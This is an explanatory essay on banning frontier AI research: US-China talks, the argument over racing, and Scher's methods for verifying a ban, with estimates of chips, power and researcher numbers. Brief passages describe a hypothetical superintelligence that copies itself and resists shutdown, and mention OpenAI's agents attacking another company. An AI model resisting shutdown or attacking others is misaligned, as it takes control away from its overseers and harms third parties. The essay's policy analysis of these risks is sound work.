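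The effect on chip sales is harder to predict. If American companies stopped building larger models, Nvidia would lose some of its best customers and would have a strong reason to seek more sales in China, though Washington could block them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he thinks Chinese chip-makers are probably many years behind. If so, China, which has about 9% of the world's AI computing power, would have trouble replacing all the research the United States gave up.

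A ban could also come with measures to slow China down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and limits on unauthorised distillation. He supports these as part of a slowdown, but they would also help to protect an American pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if China had to advance the frontier on its own, and considers the problem manageable.

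Chip controls that make it safer for one country to pause may make a joint pause harder to negotiate. The *Global Times* already treats Amodei's plan as a way of keeping China down. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why his government should trust a country that calls for restraint while cutting off China's supply of chips.

American researchers might also take their work to a third country. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump has announced, for different reasons, that he will penalise companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. If those penalties stayed in place under a ban, a company could move its engineers abroad but would be penalised for trying to build the data centres they need there.

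### China's policy and its talks with Washington

China's government shows no sign of wanting to stop. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. The government does regulate AI products closely, and companies must register many AI services and pass a security review before offering them to the public. But the 2023 regulation behind these requirements exempts research and development that does not lead to a public service. A Chinese laboratory can therefore work on a more powerful model without the approval it would need to release it.

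Chinese officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, at least in writing. A safety framework published with official backing in September 2025 lists it among the risks of AI.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described this in nearly the same words, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

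That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the other was complying.

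Trump went further the next day, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" and said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." He gave no details. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

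Nothing announced so far limits what the United States or China may train or study. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on chips and rented computing power a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

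The talks are still useful evidence against the claim that China would never agree to anything, because it has made the small concessions of agreeing to discuss the risks and to report incidents. Whether China would accept a limit on research is unknown, partly because the United States has not offered to accept one.

### Does stopping give up influence over safety?

Supporters of continued development argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so what matters most is how carefully they do it. A company or country at the frontier can study the most advanced models, find out how they fail and show others that precautions are practical. If it stops, they say, a less careful developer will build the models instead and set the standards that everyone else follows.

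Amodei calls the constructive version of this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI did too, which fits the theory. But this is only one case, and OpenAI's promise came two months after its own agents had attacked another company.

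The same reasoning applies to governments. A country with no frontier companies has fewer experts who can judge whether a foreign model is dangerous, and less to offer in a negotiation. It could also face an authoritarian rival with far better cyberweapons. For this reason Amodei still calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

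He concedes that the strategy's main weakness is that the company that pulls others towards better safety also pulls them towards faster progress. He also accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a company in second place. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that if even the best safety practices are inadequate, encouraging everyone to adopt them doesn't make up for encouraging everyone to race.

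Safety research would continue even if a country stopped training larger models. If there is still a lot to learn from today's models, researchers could spend years studying them. They would learn less about problems that appear only in more capable systems, but they would have more time before anyone in their own country built such systems.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection to a pause is about rivals, and a treaty could resolve it. Otherwise, his objection rests mainly on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety, and he would reach the same conclusion without the argument about China.

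### Does anyone gain from a system nobody can control?

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the opposite case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that, unlike a nuclear weapon, which does what its owner decides, a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. The country that built it would lose its sovereignty along with everyone else, so no government would have an interest in building one, and all should in principle be able to agree on a ban. He wants Britain to ban it at home first and then bring other countries together.

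If Browne is right, a rival's progress is no reason to join in, because coming first brings no benefit. But a government will act on this only if it believes it. Suppose a government values being first with a system it controls at 1, and a loss of control at −9. Building the system is then worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below 10%. At 5%, the value is 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, and it goes ahead. At 20%, the value is 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, and it would rather that nobody built the system.

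This result changes if the government believes a rival will build the system anyway. Suppose it values a rival's controlled system at −1 and expects the same 20% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. Letting the rival win is then worth −2.6 (−0.8 for the controlled system and −1.8 for the catastrophe), which is worse than the −1 it expects from building the system itself. Because the risk is the same either way, the government prefers winning to losing at any risk below 100%. Two governments can therefore race to build a superintelligence even if both would prefer that nobody built one.

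This reasoning fails if racing makes a catastrophe more likely, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or if stopping would make the rival more willing to stop. It also fails if loss of control is close to certain, which is roughly what Browne believes. He says nobody has found a technical way to control a system more intelligent than people.

Neither government seems that pessimistic. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, but a government that expects to keep control can call for it and still build as fast as possible.

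Governments also want many systems that fall well short of superintelligence, for medicine, industry and war. If nobody knows at what point people would lose control of AI, each government has a reason to build a model slightly more capable than the last, especially if it thinks its rivals are doing the same.

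## Could inspectors detect banned AI research?

Inspectors could probably find a very large secret data centre, but nobody has a reliable way to find ten people testing ideas on a few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher looks at how governments might search for both. He asks how one government could become confident that the others were obeying an agreement to ban some research, and leaves open which research it should ban.

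### Who might break the ban

Scher considers secret state projects, known laboratories, and academics or small groups. The main problem with a secret state project is discovering that it exists.

Inspectors already know where to find laboratories such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, but may struggle to tell their permitted work from banned work. An engineer making an existing model cheaper to run may use many of the same skills and tools as one building its successor.

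Academics and small groups may continue banned research because they believe in it. They are hard to find, but they are short of chips. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a new approach to AI that needs far less computation.

### What inspectors could do

Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight are meant to find secret projects, twelve to monitor known laboratories, five to check how declared chips are used, and three to stop dangerous systems and methods from spreading. He notes that five of the 28 are not really verification. In one of these, world leaders would declare that taking part in secret AI research is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders.

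Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. The American financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their tips help it collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People inside a state programme may care more about getting their families out than about money, so Scher also suggests asylum for relatives. Governments could also run sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a secret project and sees who accepts.

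Inspectors could also search suspected sites. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would give them access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each search would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either government could apparently block a search of its own territory, which would make searches much less useful against the two countries most able to cheat.

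Auditors could be based at known laboratories, much as American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Alternatively, an AI system could read all of a laboratory's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors never see the rest. Inspectors would have to make sure that the laboratory ran this check every time and that nobody had tricked the system into missing a violation.

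The most useful check on declared chips may be to review the methods used in each large training run. Suppose a hidden group uses its own small cluster to discover a better way to train models. To build a large model with this method, the group would probably want time on a big data centre, and inspectors would be monitoring most of those. They would look for training methods that nobody had used before the ban, which could stop the group from using its discovery even if nobody had found the group. This would not help if the group had access to a large secret data centre.

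The last three mechanisms are meant to limit the spread of AI systems that can do AI research, and of the algorithms and data behind them. For example, an agreement could cap computer code at 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. These limits would come late, since companies already use their models to speed up research. Many capable models are also free to download, and no government can recall the copies.

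### Which methods are ready

Governments could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work almost at once. They could also quickly require several employees from different parts of a company to sign statements that the company is not doing banned research. Scher thinks such statements would do little against a competent cheat.

Most of the checks on chips still need research. Inspectors cannot yet prove which data a company used to train a model, or confirm remotely which model a chip is running. They also cannot show that a model is unable to do AI research, because tests can miss an ability. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips is probably two to five years away. Until then, their proposed treaty would rely on inspectors inside data centres and require companies to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

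Even the methods that are ready come from other fields, such as finance and nuclear power, and nobody has tried them against people hiding AI research. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), Scher described verifying a research ban as one of the plan's weak points and called his list of methods a "kitchen sink approach".

### How much research fits on eight chips?

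*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that small clusters matter. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, identified 36 innovations that developers used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he read the paper that introduced it, added up the computation in the paper's experiments and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

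Scher's figure that about half of the innovations were possible with eight H100s comes from this count. Capping total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about the same share. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically.

The figure of one half is rough. Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those used the equivalent of eight H100s or less. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a large model. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

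The innovations that needed little compute are mostly older ones. Seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about seven months of computing on eight H100s. Barnett found that the amount of hardware used for a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. If that trend continued, it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cluster of that size would be easier to find. But researchers used more chips partly because they had them, and under a ban they would have a strong reason to manage with fewer.

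### Ideas that pay off only at scale

The main counterargument is that small experiments may not reveal which ideas are important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

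They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to a large training run of 2023 and estimate that switching to an early form of the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. They estimate that a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold gain from all improvements, on a scale where every tenfold gain counts equally.

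The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. A different trend at large sizes could change it considerably. The experiments also did not cover improvements made after 2023, including methods that train models to reason for longer.

Barnett and Gundlach reach different conclusions partly because Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute each one saved. If a few innovations provide most of the benefit, counting how many could be developed on eight chips is a poor way to predict how fast AI would improve.

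But the Transformer, the most valuable idea in Gundlach's study, is also one of the ideas that took the least computation in Barnett's. Its inventors ran their published experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Eight H100s could repeat all of those experiments in about three and a half hours. Establishing the better rule for dividing computation took about 10²³ FLOP, or a year's work for eight H100s.

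A hidden group could invent something as important as the Transformer and see that it worked better than the alternatives. But it would need a much larger cluster to learn how valuable the idea was or to build anything dangerous with it. The group would be most worrying if it could pass its results to someone with such a cluster.

### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of chip limits into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because a small site looks like any other building.

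Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and satellites may miss smaller sites. Scher and colleagues similarly expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think searches may become quite difficult below 100.

Public records are too incomplete to rule out hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located buildings holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. If one million chips have no known owner, 1% of them would fill two secret data centres with 5,000 chips each. Epoch AI used public information and concentrated on large sites.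 Governments could do better because they can demand sales records and question staff.

Inspectors could also look for sites that use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. That is few enough for inspectors to visit. But a government could power a hidden site with a reactor like those on warships, and the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, computing power that takes 13 megawatts today would take little more than 1 megawatt in five years.

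*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections and with records from the firms that supply data-centre equipment. Inspectors could also check building plans for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear sites. Even with these methods, inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre or another well-hidden site with good security.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

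Inspectors could keep track of the people who know how to use the chips instead of looking for the chips themselves. Scher thinks the people who could help advance frontier AI plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

The lower end of this estimate comes partly from counting names. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors that six companies listed for recent models and got 2,708, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish full lists. Far fewer people may be essential. David Luan, who was head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model.

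Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employ around a million, and tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Whether interviews are practical depends largely on who counts as a researcher. If a team of inspectors can do two interviews a day for 200 days a year, 13 teams could interview 5,000 people a year and 125 teams could interview 50,000. Interviewing 20 million people a year would take 50,000 teams.

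Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. In 1994 several countries set up a centre to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. This might be more expensive for AI researchers, whose salaries are far higher, but it would give them a reason to stay in contact with the authorities.

A list of today's leading researchers could leave out someone developing a completely different kind of AI, who may never have worked for a frontier company or attended its conferences. Inspectors looking for such a person would have little idea whom to interview.

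### When AI systems do the research

All of this monitoring becomes less useful if AI systems do most of the research, as Scher expects. A government can question scientists, check their travel records, or encourage them to defect by offering asylum, but these methods don't work on copies of a model.

Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 staff, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI systems replace all but 20 of the staff, the chance falls to about 18%.

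Inspectors would then have to monitor what AI models were doing. They could scan the questions and answers on declared chips for signs of banned research, much as companies already look for attempts to make weapons. Users could evade these scans by disguising their requests or by running a model on a single unmonitored cluster, since running a model takes relatively few chips.

Automating the research would also make part of the inspectors' job easier. Reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a scientist writes, and software can do the reading. But inspectors could do this only for AI systems running on chips they know about, so the search for hidden chips would matter even more.

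### Ten researchers and a secret data centre

Suppose ten former employees of AI companies continue banned research with eight H100s in a rented office. Elsewhere, a government that has signed the treaty runs a secret data centre with 5,000 H100s and 200 staff. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, the two projects compare as follows:

| | Ten researchers | Secret data centre |
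|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 H100s | 5,000 H100s |
| Cost of chips | About $250,000 | About $160 million |
| Power needed | About 10 kilowatts | About 6.5 megawatts |
| Time to reach 10²² FLOP | 36 days | Less than 1.5 hours |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | About 10 years | 6 days |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | About 99 years | 58 days |

Scher and colleagues assume that people will train with faster, less precise arithmetic, which would shorten all these times by about 60%. The ten researchers would still need four years to reach the treaty's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

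The small group could test many ideas on small models. It could repeat the experiments behind FlashAttention, a widely used way to make Transformers faster, in just over two days. But the experiments behind one method from 2024, which trains a model to predict several words at once, would take almost four years. If a model would normally need 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the group would have to make training about 100 times more efficient to finish in five weeks.

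The office would use about as much electricity as a home charger for an electric car, so inspectors would not detect it from its power use. Owning its eight chips would also be legal, since the draft treaty allows up to 16 chips outside monitored sites. The group could move them well within the 24 hours before a search. Even if inspectors found the chips, they would need the code or the notes to prove a crime.

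The group's main weakness would be its members. Inspectors would probably already have the names of all ten, as former frontier researchers, and might ask what they were working on. A member who quarreled with the others might report the project to claim a reward. The group might also expose itself by publishing a result, trying to recruit an eleventh member or asking to train a larger model on a monitored cluster. But if each member had the same 1% yearly chance of reporting the project, there would be about a 90% chance that nobody reported it in a given year.

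The secret data centre is far more dangerous, because it could train a prohibited model in less than a week. It would also leave many more traces. Somebody would have to divert 5,000 chips, build the cooling system and supply as much electricity as thousands of homes use. Some of the scientists would have to disappear from their old jobs or pretend to be doing other work. But a 6.5-megawatt site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably, so inspectors might depend on noticing a missing shipment or hearing from a frightened employee.

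The two projects would be more dangerous together. If the ten researchers found a way to cut the computation needed for training to a third and the government obtained it, the data centre could finish 58 days' worth of training in 19 days. A research ban is meant to prevent this. But a government with 200 staff might find the same method itself, so catching the small group might not delay the government much.

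### Privacy, academic freedom and trade secrets

A system that could catch the ten researchers would also monitor thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The draft treaty suggests monitoring the employment of anyone who used to work on a restricted topic or now works on something close to it. A version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, would monitor their whereabouts too. Scher also lists software that records what researchers do on their work computers, and secure offices where phones are not allowed.

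Screening so many people would produce a lot of false accusations. Suppose 100 out of 50,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a lie-detector test catches 80% of the guilty but wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 80 violators and 4,990 innocent people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be guilty. Scher accepts that scientists have not shown lie-detector tests to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. That investigation could seriously harm a researcher whose job depends on a security clearance.

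Academic freedom would also suffer. The treaty would forbid governments to support prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Laboratories doing controlled research might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication. Scher points out that reviewers cannot easily predict what a project will lead to. A cautious reviewer would probably refuse doubtful cases, because the public would blame the reviewer for a dangerous discovery but would never hear about a useful one that a refusal had prevented.

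In the United States, courts might strike down some of these rules. Since 1946, the government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that was constitutional. Scher thinks the question is still open.

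Companies would worry about their trade secrets, since the treaty suggests that the United States and China provide the auditors inside selected laboratories. Its technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to both governments. Chinese officials could end up reading an American company's code, and vice versa. Besides harming companies commercially, this could spread the methods the treaty is meant to contain. Automated review that reports only violations would reduce the problem if both governments trusted the software.

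The powers could also be abused for other purposes, and Scher names political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research as possible results. A government could accuse a critic of doing banned research and use the treaty to search his files. The treaty's promise to protect whistleblowers would be hardest to keep in authoritarian countries, where they would need it most, because the government could treat a report to international inspectors as spying. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity, a frightening charge to face if the definition is unclear.

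### What supporters say in reply

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main reply is that the alternative is worse for freedom. If companies continue, they argue, one to ten people might control a superintelligence and could hold more power than any government has had. This reply is strong if you think that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and that the treaty would stop it. Someone who doubts either would see the treaty as bringing definite surveillance in exchange for protection that might be unnecessary or ineffective.

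They also argue that limits on research would spare ordinary people from surveillance later. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in about two and a half years a single H100 will do what a cluster of 16 does today. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers. By watching some researchers now, a government might avoid watching everyone who owns a powerful computer. This argument depends on the research ban slowing that improvement.

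The proposed safeguards are narrow powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use those powers. The treaty would also leave research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. These measures would help most in countries that already have independent courts.

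A government could also choose the less intrusive methods. Scher thinks whistleblower programmes carry little risk of abuse, and inspectors can look for large data centres without reading anyone's messages. These methods would miss some small groups. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a small group can achieve with a few chips and help from an AI system, which may change quickly as models improve.
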